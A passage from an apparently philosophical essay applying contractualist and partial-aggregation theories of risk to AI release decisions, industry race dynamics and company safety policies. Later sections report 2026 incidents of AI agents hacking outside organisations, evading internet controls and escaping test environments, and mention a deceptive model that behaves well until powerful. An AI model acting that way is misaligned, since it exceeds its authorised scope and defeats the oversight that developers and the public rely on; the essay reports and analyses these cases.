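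Other philosophers have mixed the two perspectives. Walen (2020) argues in *Risks and weak aggregation* that different kinds of cases need different models of risk, and reserves the ex ante model for cases in which people's claims on the agent don't conflict. Most AI releases would not qualify, because people who gain a lot from a release have reason to support it and those who gain nothing have reason to oppose it.

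### Replies on behalf of partial aggregation

Wu thinks that Horton has found a problem about making choices over time, because the same difficulty arises when there is no risk at all. Suppose that twenty arms outweigh one life, twenty fingers outweigh one arm, and no number of fingers outweighs a life. You face three choices, each about different people:

| Day | You can save | Or you can save |
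|---|---|---|
| Monday | 2 lives | 40 arms |
| Tuesday | 80 arms | 1,600 fingers |
| Wednesday | 3,200 fingers | 1 life |

A partial aggregationist who decides each day separately will save the arms on Monday, the fingers on Tuesday and the life on Wednesday, for a total of one life, 40 arms and 1,600 fingers. If she had made the opposite choice each day, she would have saved twice as many of each.

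A critic who uses this to argue against partial aggregation has to assume that a choice in a series has the same status as the same choice made alone, that a series is permissible if each of its steps is, and that choosing a series is like choosing its final result all at once. Wu points out that these assumptions cause problems in other cases. In one, a machine with a thousand settings pays you $10,000 for each barely noticeable increase in pain. Each increase seems worth accepting, but you shouldn't choose excruciating pain and ten million dollars over no pain and no money.

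Wu argues that the assumptions combine two incompatible ways of thinking. We can consider only what the present choice affects, so the people involved on Tuesday give us no reason to do anything on Monday. Or we can choose the best series of actions and stick to it. Horton objects that, on the first approach, we would have to save the larger group if we could do it all on Monday, but not if we had to spread the work over three days. On the second, he objects, what we should do on Monday would depend on whether we will die of a weak heart before Tuesday. Wu replies that each objection relies on the way of thinking that the other objection attacks, so partial aggregationists should pick one and accept its consequences.

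Wu suggests that it may be right to evaluate each choice separately when the choices affect different people, and to plan the whole series when they repeatedly affect the same person. If so, a company that makes 50 of the 1,000 decisions should consider them together, because they all endanger the same people. The suggestion is less helpful for the 950 decisions made by others, because Wu is discussing what one agent should do over time, and no developer can choose its rivals' releases.

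*Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* (Hart 2024) defends partial aggregation against an earlier argument of Horton's, which also involves no risk. Suppose a hospital can save five people from each losing a limb or save one man from dying, and we think it should help the five. In a separate choice, it can save a thousand people's fingers or save a hundred people from paraplegia, and we think it should save the fingers. The hospital then merges the wards, putting the dying man with the people facing paraplegia and the people losing limbs with those losing fingers. Hart thinks the hospital should now help the dying man's ward, although neither group in it had priority before the merger.

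He argues that every partial aggregationist has to accept reversals like this, and that they aren't so strange. A football team with better individual players can lose to a team whose players work well together. Similarly, combining the wards changes which claims compete with each other. The limbs can now be compared with the paraplegia, which is closer to them in seriousness than death is. The limbs lose to the paraplegia, and the fingers are irrelevant to the man's life, so nothing is left to outweigh it. Hart thinks it is more respectful to compare claims of similar strength, because the hospital can then tell patients who lose out that it was helping people in a similar position.

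He does reject versions of partial aggregation on which a winning group can lose after we add more and stronger claims to its side than to the other. He also answers Horton's worry that the verdict might depend on whether your arms are long enough to press two buttons at once. He replies that you should judge the two choices separately, even if you make them simultaneously, unless one limits your options in the other.

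By that standard, independent AI releases remain separate decisions, but a release that commits a company to building a more dangerous successor should be judged together with that successor. Hart's defence doesn't cover risk, so a partial aggregationist still needs a view like Francis's or Lazar's to decide how much one release's small risk counts.

### What a contractualist gives up

Francis keeps part of contractualism's individualism. On his view, only individual people have claims, and nobody's claim becomes stronger because others share it. But he drops Scanlon's further requirement that we settle conflicts by comparing individuals' reasons, and he acknowledges that what he keeps is compatible even with utilitarianism. He thinks giving up this weaker condition too would have a significant drawback, because anyone who did so would need a new answer to the utilitarian who says that enough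 headaches together make a stronger claim than one person's claim to life.

The drawback of dropping Scanlon's requirement is clear from the Texans' point of view. If you told a Texan that you were letting her die to spare each New Yorker a one-in-10,000 risk, she could answer that no New Yorker had nearly as much at stake, and that in all probability nobody in New York would die if you saved her. An ex ante contractualist would normally find this answer decisive. Likewise, if a release would certainly save 100,000 dying patients but add 1 in 9,500 to the risk of extinction, a developer who sums the claims must let the patients die, because 840,000 expected deaths outweigh 100,000 certain ones.

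Summing can also work against the people who get nothing from AI. The permission in the earlier example takes four years of expected life from everyone but gives nine people in ten an extra five, so a contractualist rejects it and a utilitarian accepts it. Partial aggregation also supports accepting it if a claim to one year of life is relevant to a claim to four, and it probably is.

Contractualists could avoid these problems by keeping the ban on summing and accepting that complaints are only one part of morality. Frick takes this position in response to cases like Ted and the 800 New Yorkers. As Francis reports, Frick thinks that complaints give us reasons of equity, which usually favour known victims, but that we also have reasons to improve people's well-being, which can outweigh them when a larger number of unknown people would benefit. Someone who agrees with him can say that a single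 AI release is wrong because the expected number of deaths is 840,000, even though nobody has a strong complaint against it and the developer wrongs no particular person.

Lazar objects that if reasons of well-being can outweigh complaints, some number of headaches will outweigh a life. Frick accepts that an adequate account must rule this out. But Francis argues that an account that lets enough unknown deaths outweigh a known one, and never lets headaches do so, is already a theory of partial aggregation under risk, so it's unclear why we still need complaints to decide such cases. Frick's position is therefore most useful to someone who thinks that complaints matter for another reason, such as explaining what developers owe to each person they endanger. It doesn't settle how many small benefits would justify a release.

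## When dividing the risk changes the verdict

Contractualists who compare complaints one by one don't have to say how many small benefits would justify a release, but they must still decide whether to compare complaints about a single release or about all 1,000 decisions together. This choice matters less often than it may seem, because a single release carries only a thousandth of the risk but usually also brings only a small part of the benefit.

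Whether the choice matters depends on who gets the benefits. None of the philosophers discussed so far works this out, so the patterns and rule below are inferred from how ex ante contractualists weigh complaints.

Gains and risks need a common scale. On the scale used here, a gain has a weight of 0.01 if it matters as much to someone as removing a 1% chance of dying, which is worth about five months of life to a person with forty years left. The complaint against a single decision then has a weight of about 0.0001, and the complaint against all the decisions together has a weight of 0.1. For this comparison, it doesn't matter whether a contractualist gets the second figure from the general permission or from what the developers do together.

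### Who gets the gains

Suppose the benefits of the 1,000 decisions are spread in one of these ways.

| Who gains | Gain from one decision | One person's gain from all 1,000 | Verdict on one decision | Verdict on all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, every time | 0.0002 | 0.2 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
| A different person each time | 0.01 | 0.01 | Go ahead | Stop |
| The same person every time | 0.0005 | 0.5 | Go ahead | Go ahead |
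| A different named patient each time, who would otherwise die | 1 | 1 | Go ahead | Go ahead |

When everyone gains from every decision, each person can weigh her own gain against her own risk. She gets about three days of life from each decision and loses a day and a half. Over all 1,000 she gains eight years and loses four. The ratio is two to one either way, so nobody has a complaint. If each gain were worth only 18 hours, everybody would lose either way. (The ratio isn't perfectly constant, because the increments add up to 10.5% and the whole risk is 10%, but this matters only for gains within about 5% of the increment.)

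Gains may also shrink over time. Suppose the first 500 decisions give everyone 0.0003 each and the last 500 give everyone 0.00003 each. The total gain is 0.165, which justifies a risk of 0.1, yet each of the last 500 decisions exposes everyone to a risk that outweighs its gain. Judging decisions one at a time is stricter here. A contractualist who judges all 1,000 decisions together can reach the same answer only if she also considers permitting just the first 500.

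The verdict reverses when a different person gains from each decision. Each decision gives somebody the equivalent of five months of life, and her complaint against cancelling it is about 95 times stronger than anyone's complaint against going ahead. But after all 1,000 decisions, each of these people has gained five months and lost four years, and everybody else has just lost four years. Everyone, including the 1,000 who gained, would have had better prospects without these decisions.

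When the same person gains every time, her gains add up as the risk does. An investor who gets the equivalent of a week of life from each decision gets twenty years from all of them. Even after subtracting the four years she loses to the risk, she has a much stronger complaint than anyone else. This result is unattractive, since 8 billion people run a 10% risk of death for one investor's benefit, but it comes from comparing complaints one by one, not from judging the decisions together. In practice her thousandth payment would be worth much less to her than her first, so later decisions would start to fail even when judged singly.

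When each decision saves a different named patient from certain death, the patient's complaint outweighs everyone else's, whether the decisions are judged one at a time or all together. A rescued patient still faces the 10% risk of extinction, so cancelling all the decisions would lower her chance of survival by 90 percentage points, while going ahead with them lowers anybody else's by 10. Judging the decisions together therefore doesn't forbid a programme that saves 1,000 people and kills 800 million in expectation.

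Steuwer replies to a similar worry, that the ex ante view neglects victims nobody can identify. He thinks that enough statistical victims could justify departing from contractualism, just as avoiding a catastrophe can justify overriding someone's rights. If so, 800 million expected deaths would surely be enough. But the 840,000 expected deaths from one release might also be enough, and then dividing the risk wouldn't change the verdict.

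### Patients nobody can name yet

Suppose instead that each decision will save one life, but nobody knows whose. If everyone alive is equally likely to be the one saved, each person's chance of rescue is 1 in 8 billion. Each person's complaint against the added risk is then about 840,000 times stronger than their complaint against losing that chance. An ex ante contractualist must now forbid every decision, although each still saves one life.

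A developer usually knows something in between. Suppose that each release targets a different fatal disease and will save a random 1,000 of its 100,000 patients. Each patient then gains a 1% chance of survival, which is worth 0.01. Each release passes on its own, but the 1,000 releases together fail because the gains go to different people each time.

Steuwer would object to giving names so much importance. He imagines a doctor with two unconscious patients, Deborah and Eric. One has disease x and the other has disease y, but the doctor can't tell which is which, and she has to give both the same treatment. She knows that any treatment that helps one will fail the other. But if she thinks of them by name, each seems to face the same fifty-fifty gamble, as though their interests didn't conflict. Steuwer thinks she should instead ask what "the patient with disease x" and "the patient with disease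 y" could each say.

Similarly, if a woman's tumour already has the mutation that a new drug will target, her claim to the drug has full weight on Steuwer's view, even if nobody knows who she is. If later chance events will settle who benefits, each person's claim is discounted to match her small chance of benefiting. A developer might not know which of these cases it faces.

Ex post contractualists would be more permissive here, although their view has a reputation for forbidding too much. Because somebody is certain to be saved, they would give that person's claim full weight, whoever she turns out to be, but they would still discount everyone's complaint about extinction.

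The verdict can also depend on when the judgement is made. Francis mentions Otsuka's suggestion that even people who refuse to add up claims could defend a government policy of saving the larger expected number, because the policy is in everyone's interest beforehand. Suppose a government decides, before anyone falls ill, whether developers may add to the risk of extinction to save named patients. Each person has a 1 in 8 million chance of being one of the 1,000 patients and a 1 in 10 chance of dying in the extinction, so everyone should want the government to forbid developers to do so.

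Frick's decomposition test requires judging each action by itself. When the first patient falls ill, turning her away, judged this way, means letting her die for certain to spare everyone else a risk of 1 in 9,500. If the test applies to refusals, the government can't keep to the policy everyone wanted.

### The rule

If we compare individual claims one by one, dividing the risk reverses the verdict when the gains go to different people and each gain outweighs the risk one decision adds but not the whole risk. In the running example, this means any gain worth between a day and a half and four years of life.

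This is because the risk falls on the same people every time. The strongest complaint against going ahead is about a thousand times larger for all 1,000 decisions than for one, while the strongest complaint against stopping stays the same size because the gains go to different people. In Steuwer's case of the Californian counties, by contrast, no resident faces more than one release.

The ends of the range are approximate, because the people who gain also bear the risk. Suppose each decision gives a different person a gain of 0.15. If all 1,000 go ahead, each of these people is better off by only 0.05, while someone who got nothing still has a complaint of 0.1. A person who gains needs more than 0.2 to have the strongest complaint. For the same reason, a single decision has to give her more than about 0.0002. Corrected for this, the range runs from about three days to eight years.

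The range narrows if people gain more than once. Leaving the doubling aside, someone who gains from 50 of the decisions must get less than 0.002 from each for her total to stay below the whole risk. For someone who gains from all 1,000, no range is left. The range widens if the same risk is divided among more decisions. If the 10% came from 10,000 decisions, each would reduce everyone's expected life by under four hours, and a gain worth an evening would be enough to justify any one of them.

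The employee whose job depended on every stage of a divided release gains at each stage, but her gains don't add up to a larger one, so her case belongs with those in which different people gain.

### Ignoring small risks

So far every risk has counted, however small. Many people think some risks are too small to bother with, and decision theorists call these *de minimis*. An example from Steuwer gives this view some support. You can save only one of two people, and saving the first means calling an ambulance, which has a tiny chance of killing someone on the way. If tiny risks always counted, you would have to save the second person for that reason alone. Steuwer thinks such a trivial risk shouldn't decide whom you save.

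Suppose a contractualist ignores any risk below 1 in 1,000. Every increment in the running example is then too small to count, so a developer may go ahead for any gain, and the lower end of the range falls from a day and a half to nothing. The cut-off also creates new reversals. Suppose each decision gives everyone a gain worth 18 hours and takes away a day and a half. Without the cut-off, the decisions fail however we divide the risk. With it, each decision passes, even though together they give everyone two years and take away four.

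The same difficulty applies to safety work. *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) is about whether small probabilities undermine longtermism. A summary of the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum describes an asteroid heading for Earth and a set of defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If we ignore any defence that probably won't make a difference, we launch none. But if there were 20,000 defences, each with an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of working, launching them all would have a more than 99.99% chance of stopping the asteroid.

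Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) argue in *Against the De Minimis Principle* that a theory of how people ought to decide should not include cut-offs. In their view, a cut-off either leads us to ignore risks that we shouldn't, including the sure death of a person, or is one that ordinary people with limited time and information can't use. For example, if someone will certainly die from one of 10,000 equally likely causes, each cause has a probability of 1 in 10,000, so with a cut-off of 1 in 1,000 we would ignore them all.

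Aven and Seif had defended the de minimis principle as useful for handling risk in practice. Stefánsson and Lundgren's later article, *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (2022), restates the problem as a choice between applying the cut-off locally, to each decision, and globally, to the total. In the running example, a local cut-off excuses all 1,000 decisions, but a global one excuses none of them because the total is 10%. To apply a global cut-off, though, each developer has to estimate what everyone else's decisions add, so the cut-off saves her no work.

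Smith (2022), in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, tries to avoid such problems by sorting risks by how abnormal they are instead of how improbable. For example, it is very improbable that a particular ticket will win a large lottery, but it wouldn't be abnormal. This version may be better suited to extinction risk, because dividing a risk among more decisions makes each part less probable but doesn't obviously make it more abnormal. If a catastrophe would be the normal result of a hazard that the industry already knows about, a developer couldn't ignore her share merely because it was small. But developers who think their models are basically safe would say that a catastrophe would be highly abnormal, and people would have to settle that dispute first. Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023), in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, give three arguments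 against the view, aimed mainly at its reliance on a cut-off. Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, answers them and suggests ways to develop the view.

Ex post contractualists sometimes use a different cut-off, based on whether there will be a victim. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, says that a plausible ex post view won't be concerned with minute risks that fall below a threshold of foreseeability. A harm is foreseeable if it is nearly certain that at least one person will suffer it, which he says is roughly so when each of *n* people faces a probability of 1/*n*. (With independent risks, the chance of at least one victim is then only about 63%, so the threshold should probably be somewhat higher.)

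Endörfer writes about routine activities such as flying, and the threshold gives odd results when applied to extinction. An independent risk of 1 in a billion to everyone alive would be foreseeable, since it would kill about eight people, but a 10% risk of extinction wouldn't be, because it would probably kill nobody. Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount harms below the threshold instead of ignoring them, and they should do so for extinction.

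### Ignoring small claims

Partial aggregation also has a cut-off, which applies to claims instead of risks, and it can reverse the verdict even when each release saves a named patient. Suppose a claim is relevant only if it is at least a twentieth as strong as its strongest competitor. A release that saves one named patient then goes ahead, because her claim is about 9,500 times stronger than each of the 8 billion complaints against the release, so none of them counts. If we judge all 1,000 releases together, each person's complaint has a strength of 0.1 and each patient's claim has a strength of 0.9. The complaints are a ninth as strong, so they are relevant, and 800 million expected deaths easily outweigh 1,000 patients.

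Curran's test of relevance, which depends on what burdens a person may refuse for her own sake, gives a similar result. Perhaps we would have to accept a risk of 1 in 9,500 to save a stranger's life, but few people think we would have to accept 1 in 10.

The verdict reverses because a person's complaint is too weak to count until she adds up all the risks she faces. Francis counts weak complaints from the start, so his view forbids both the single release and the whole series.

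### Who gains from AI releases

The benefits of real AI releases go to several groups at once, so one release can fit more than one pattern.

Staff are the clearest case of gains that go to different people. The engineer's complaint of about 0.002 against cancelling a release is well inside the range, so her interest can justify her company's release but not the industry's total risk. The same is true of a small supplier whose business depends on one product.

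Founders and early investors gain from most of their own company's releases but not from its rivals'. Suppose an investor gains 0.001 from each of 50 releases, or 0.05 in total. That easily outweighs the 0.5% risk that those 50 releases add, but it is only half of the 10% risk that all the companies create together, so even she would be better off if none of the companies' releases went ahead. Someone with shares in every AI company is closer to the person who gains from every release. The weight of these gains depends on what the money does for the investor, and someone who is already rich would probably not accept much extra risk of dying for another million dollars.

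Users benefit from many releases by many companies, so their gains accumulate along with the risk. For users, dividing the risk therefore makes little difference to the verdict, which depends mostly on how much the products improve their lives. But new models often replace old ones, and someone who already has a good assistant may gain little from a slightly better one.

People who don't use AI bear the same risk and get no benefit. Endörfer concentrates on cases like this, where one group gets all the benefits of an activity and another only bears the risk. He admits that this simplifies how benefits are usually spread, but thinks many real activities leave some people as net losers. To outweigh the complaints of people who get nothing, users' gains must be worth more than about 0.2 over the whole series, or eight years of life, not just the four years that each user loses.

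Patients rarely fit the pattern of named rescues, because hardly anyone can say that one particular release will save one particular person. A patient with an incurable disease is more likely to gain a little from each of many releases, as researchers use successive models to look for a treatment. Leo's chance of a cure, for example, rose to 20% if developers released freely. His gains add up, so they may justify a large total risk if there is no safer way to get most of them. Healthy people who may fall ill later, a group that includes nearly everyone, get a smaller gain of the same kind.

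Developers could in principle change the pattern by paying the people they endanger. Endörfer considers people under a flight path who each face a one-in-a-million risk of an injury that would take $500,000 to put right. Paying each of them 50 cents beforehand has the same expected value as paying $500,000 to whoever is injured, so on the ex ante view they have no reason to prefer the second scheme. He finds it callous to tell a farmer who has lost an arm that the 50 cents was all they were owed.

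Developers could only compensate people for extinction beforehand. If a life is worth a million dollars, a low figure, each person should get about $105 for one release, or $840 billion across everyone alive. For the whole risk, each person should get $100,000, which adds up to several times the world's annual economic output. Developers couldn't pay that in cash, so if they can compensate people at all, it would have to be through benefits of the technology itself, such as cheaper goods or better medicine that reaches everyone.

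## How much risk one developer's decision adds

The figure of 1 in 9,500 comes from assuming that a thousand equal decisions make up the whole risk. A real developer would have to estimate her own figure by comparing her release with some other situation, the *baseline*, and different baselines can give very different answers.

### Added risk, stand-alone risk and shares

She could measure the risk from her release in at least three ways:

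- The *added risk* is the total risk if she releases minus the total risk if she doesn't, given what everyone else would do in each case.
- The *stand-alone risk* is the risk her release would create if nobody else did anything dangerous.
- Her *share* is what she gets when we divide the total risk among everyone who contributes to it.

In the running example, it hardly matters which measure of risk she uses. The stand-alone risk of each decision is 0.0105%, and an equal share of the 10% total is 0.01%. The added risk is about 0.0095%, which is lower than the stand-alone risk because there is a 10% chance that one of the other decisions would be fatal anyway.

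The measures give different results when one release makes another redundant. Suppose two laboratories, North and South, have each built a model that could help terrorists design the same weapon. The terrorists need only one model, so releasing either creates a 4% risk of extinction, and releasing the other as well adds nothing. Each laboratory would release its model if the other did not. If North holds back, South's release still leaves everyone facing a 4% risk, so North's release adds no risk. The same is true of South's, even though the two releases together create the whole 4%.

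Stand-alone risks, by contrast, overstate the total. Each is 4%, so they sum to 8%, twice the risk people actually face. Equal shares of 2% sum to the right total, but nobody would be two percentage points safer if North stopped. Shares also depend on how we count the contributors. If North splits into two companies that both release the model, South's share falls from 2% to 1.33%, even though South has done nothing differently. Dividing the total might be a fair way to decide what each laboratory should pay towards testing, but it is a poor guide to whether to release, as Parfit's case of the four rescuers suggests.

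Ex ante contractualists compare acting with not acting, so they have to measure complaints by the risk an action adds. If they judge each decision separately, they have to permit both laboratories to release. Adding up complaints across people doesn't change this, because each of the eight billion complaints is zero. To condemn both releases, a contractualist has to judge the general permission to release or what the laboratories do together.

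How much risk a second release adds depends on the kind of danger. If the danger is that each model might escape its developer's control, South's release adds a second chance of extinction. At a 4% risk per release, the total is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, and either laboratory can lower it by about 3.8 percentage points by holding back its model. So "someone else would release it anyway" is a much better excuse for risking misuse than for risking loss of control.

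Replacement is also rarely certain. Suppose a release carries a risk *d*, and that holding back would lead a rival, with probability *r*, to make an extra release that carries a risk *d′*. If the risks are small, the added risk is roughly

*d* − *r* × *d′*.

If both releases carry 2% and *r* is 0.9, the added risk is 0.2%, or about a month of expected life lost for someone with forty years left. If the rival's model would carry 3%, the added risk is −0.7%, so releasing makes everyone safer. A small change in the developer's estimate of the rival's risk can therefore turn a serious complaint against releasing into a reason to release.

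Even if a rival is certain to release an equally dangerous model three months later, a developer that holds back postpones a 2% risk by three months, which gives each person just under two days of expected life. If safety researchers used those months to cut the rival's risk from 2% to 1.8%, each person would gain about another month. Most of the value of a delay therefore depends on how people use the time.

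### A few large decisions

Dividing the risk into a thousand equal parts favors developers because it makes each decision's share small. Just five decisions that each add 2% make a total risk of 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. Each one takes almost ten months of expected life from someone with forty years left. That person's complaint is about 190 times as strong as the complaint against a decision in the running example, and much stronger than that of an engineer who would lose the equivalent of a month of life if her company held back. With so few decisions, each risk is too large to discount as small. Judging the decisions one at a time gives a different verdict from judging them together only for gains worth between roughly ten months and four years of life.

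The other 995 decisions could each add a risk of about 1 in 229,000, or an expected loss of an hour and a half of life, which would make up the rest of the 10%. An average over all 1,000 decisions would not describe either group accurately.

A developer may not know which kind of decision she faces. If five decisions in a thousand each add 2% and she can't tell which five, each of the thousand carries an expected risk of 1 in 10,000, and the complaint against it is small again. But she can't rely on ignorance that she could easily remove. If a quick check narrowed the thousand to 50 that might add the 2%, each of those would carry an expected risk of 0.2%, or a month of life, and would deserve a much closer look.

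The use of AI to speed up AI research is one plausible source of large increments of risk. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found that scores on Anthropic's version of a standard capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI, much of it through models that Anthropic had not released.

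METR measured speed, not danger. But if the danger comes from AI that builds better AI, the riskiest decision may be to start using a new model inside the company, months before any release. People outside the company may not learn of that decision until long after it is too late to object.

### Speeding up rivals

A release can also add risk by changing what other companies do. It shows them that a method works, and it may push them to shorten their own testing to avoid losing customers.

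In a November 2026 essay, Dario Amodei said that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. He is an interested party, since he used these figures to argue that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice. But the figures are also awkward for him, because rivals that follow within months are more likely to replace whatever a company withholds and are quick to take up whatever it reveals.

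Anthropic seems to accept this second point. When METR published its findings, the company withheld many details. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish explained that revealing what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. He admitted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices if it leads, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

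Many experts regard the race itself as dangerous. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave competitive dynamics between developers or states a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody takes further measures, by a fairly low bar for what counts as a catastrophe. Only dangerous capabilities scored as high for expected severity.

The effect on rivals can be larger than the direct effect. Suppose a release directly adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of extinction, but also leads four competitors to drop a month of testing, which adds 0.05 points for each of them. The total added risk is then 0.21 points, about 21 times the direct risk, and it shortens the life expectancy of someone with forty years left by about a month. On the increment view, that loss is just enough to match the complaint of the engineer who would lose her job.

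A developer might object that she isn't responsible when her rivals choose to cut corners. But she can't say this while also defending her release by saying that rivals would have gone ahead anyway. If she counts rivals' responses when they lower the risk she adds, she also has to count them when they raise it.

### Warnings from early failures

Some releases might lower later risk by going visibly wrong. For example, a release might add 0.01 percentage points of extinction risk but have a 1% chance of causing an accident that frightens governments into cutting the remaining risk from 10% to 5%. That chance lowers expected risk by 0.05 percentage points, five times what the release adds, so even a careless release can reduce extinction risk overall.

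In a related argument, Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne claim that preventing small accidents might make people complacent and so reduce the chance of a ban on dangerous AI research. They argue that it might be better to let accidents happen and then use them to win support for a ban. Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is permissible to raise the chance of serious harm for the sake of a benefit that may never come. They also doubt that the plan would work. Companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a technical fault they have fixed, and a very large one may come too late. A deceptive model might behave well until it is powerful enough not to need to, in which case there would be no warning.

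Events in 2026 support some of this. After several incidents in which AI agents hacked outside organisations, Amodei called for a slowdown. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump did not, according to The Indian Express. So the warnings had some effect, though not enough to produce a ban. The prediction about technical faults also held up fairly well. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces a critic's list of complaints about Anthropic. One concerns a letter to Congress that described its models' break-ins as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration". Anthropic later walked the letter back.

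A developer can warn people without causing an accident, by publishing what went wrong in testing and letting outsiders look at it. If she has that option, she can't justify a dangerous release by the lessons people might learn from its failure.

### How company policies treat rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, used to set a standard for stand-alone risk. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that the old policy listed the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each level of capability, and that Anthropic committed to pausing if it didn't have them, whatever its rivals did.

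Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, introduced an appendix of commitments that depend on what competitors do. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, explains why. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others carried on without strong ones, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

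The full appendix is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026). It covers three situations involving "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
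| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can show that the risk is contained | To match or exceed the competitors' safeguards, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

If North and South both adopted these rules, neither would have to stop. Each has a close rival, so neither is clearly in the lead, and neither can show that the other has contained the risk. A single careless competitor releases every careful one from the promise to delay. Anthropic (2026) has since clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that isn't a commitment people can hold it to.

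The policy also covers cases where Anthropic goes ahead partly because of what others are doing. It calls this a marginal risk analysis, which it defines as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower given "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic cannot avoid those risks alone, but the leading companies could avoid them together. If the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report, and Anthropic must describe what it has done to encourage regulation. Anthropic also promises to say when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk others impose.

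OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has a similar clause. Under the framework, the company's leadership decides whether to deploy a model, and a board committee oversees the decision. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says that it "may adjust" its own requirements. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level, which presumably means more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

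The conditions rule out simply copying the most reckless company, but they apply to one adjustment at a time. If ten companies each made an adjustment that seemed too small to be meaningful, the total could still be large, so the clause would have to count other companies' adjustments too.

### Risk ratings

Developers tend to rate risks in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the expected harm from known *misalignment* (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is low, and that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. The report says Anthropic is "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment does exist.

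A contractualist needs to know how large a "low" risk is. For someone with forty years left to live, a risk of 1 in 1,000 shortens life expectancy by about two weeks, and a risk of 1 in a million by about twenty minutes.

Outside reviewers can partly check the ratings. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive access to private data, though Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review.

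A company can also judge that it has met a threshold even though its latest model has not. On 10 November, while preparing to go public, Anthropic told the US securities regulator that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on its rate of progress and the models it expected to build. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this filing with the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's report on that model's abilities and risks. In the card, dated one day earlier, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain. Zinner notes that both statements can be true. Someone who assesses each model separately could therefore pass every model while the company crosses its own threshold.

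Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a *Financial Times* report. But crossing the threshold requires a delay only if Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to get when its rivals are a few months behind.

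### The pauses of 2026

Companies have sometimes paused work when nothing required them to. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into other companies. Axios reported that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so their clause about rivals may not last. In late September, OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models after another agent got round its internet controls, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for October that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. About seven weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to a Techkoll headline.

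These pauses dealt with a danger from the company's own agents, which were escaping from its test environments. Another company's decision to carry on would not have recreated the danger from those agents. The pauses therefore reduced the risk even if nobody else stopped, though perhaps by less than the company hoped.

Anthropic also delayed a model, though no incident forced it to. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work, has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and has set up restricted computing clusters that make its models harder to steal. Using a delay this way makes it more valuable than the extra weeks alone. Better security also makes it less likely that a less careful developer will obtain the same model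 through theft.

The six-week delay shows that a company can take some precautions that no agreement requires, but not that it can stop alone for as long as it likes. By Amodei's figures, six weeks is less than the gap between leading companies, so the delay doesn't test his claim that a long pause by one developer could make the world less safe.

### "Someone else will do it"

Amodei probably gives the best case for building dangerous technology because others will. He thinks the danger of AI development depends on how carefully developers build, test and restrain their models, so the chance of disaster isn't fixed. A careful company at the frontier can invent safeguards that others adopt, and can show that responsible practices are affordable. For example, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that rivals then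 take more interest in them. He argues that a company run this way can make the total risk lower than if it didn't exist.

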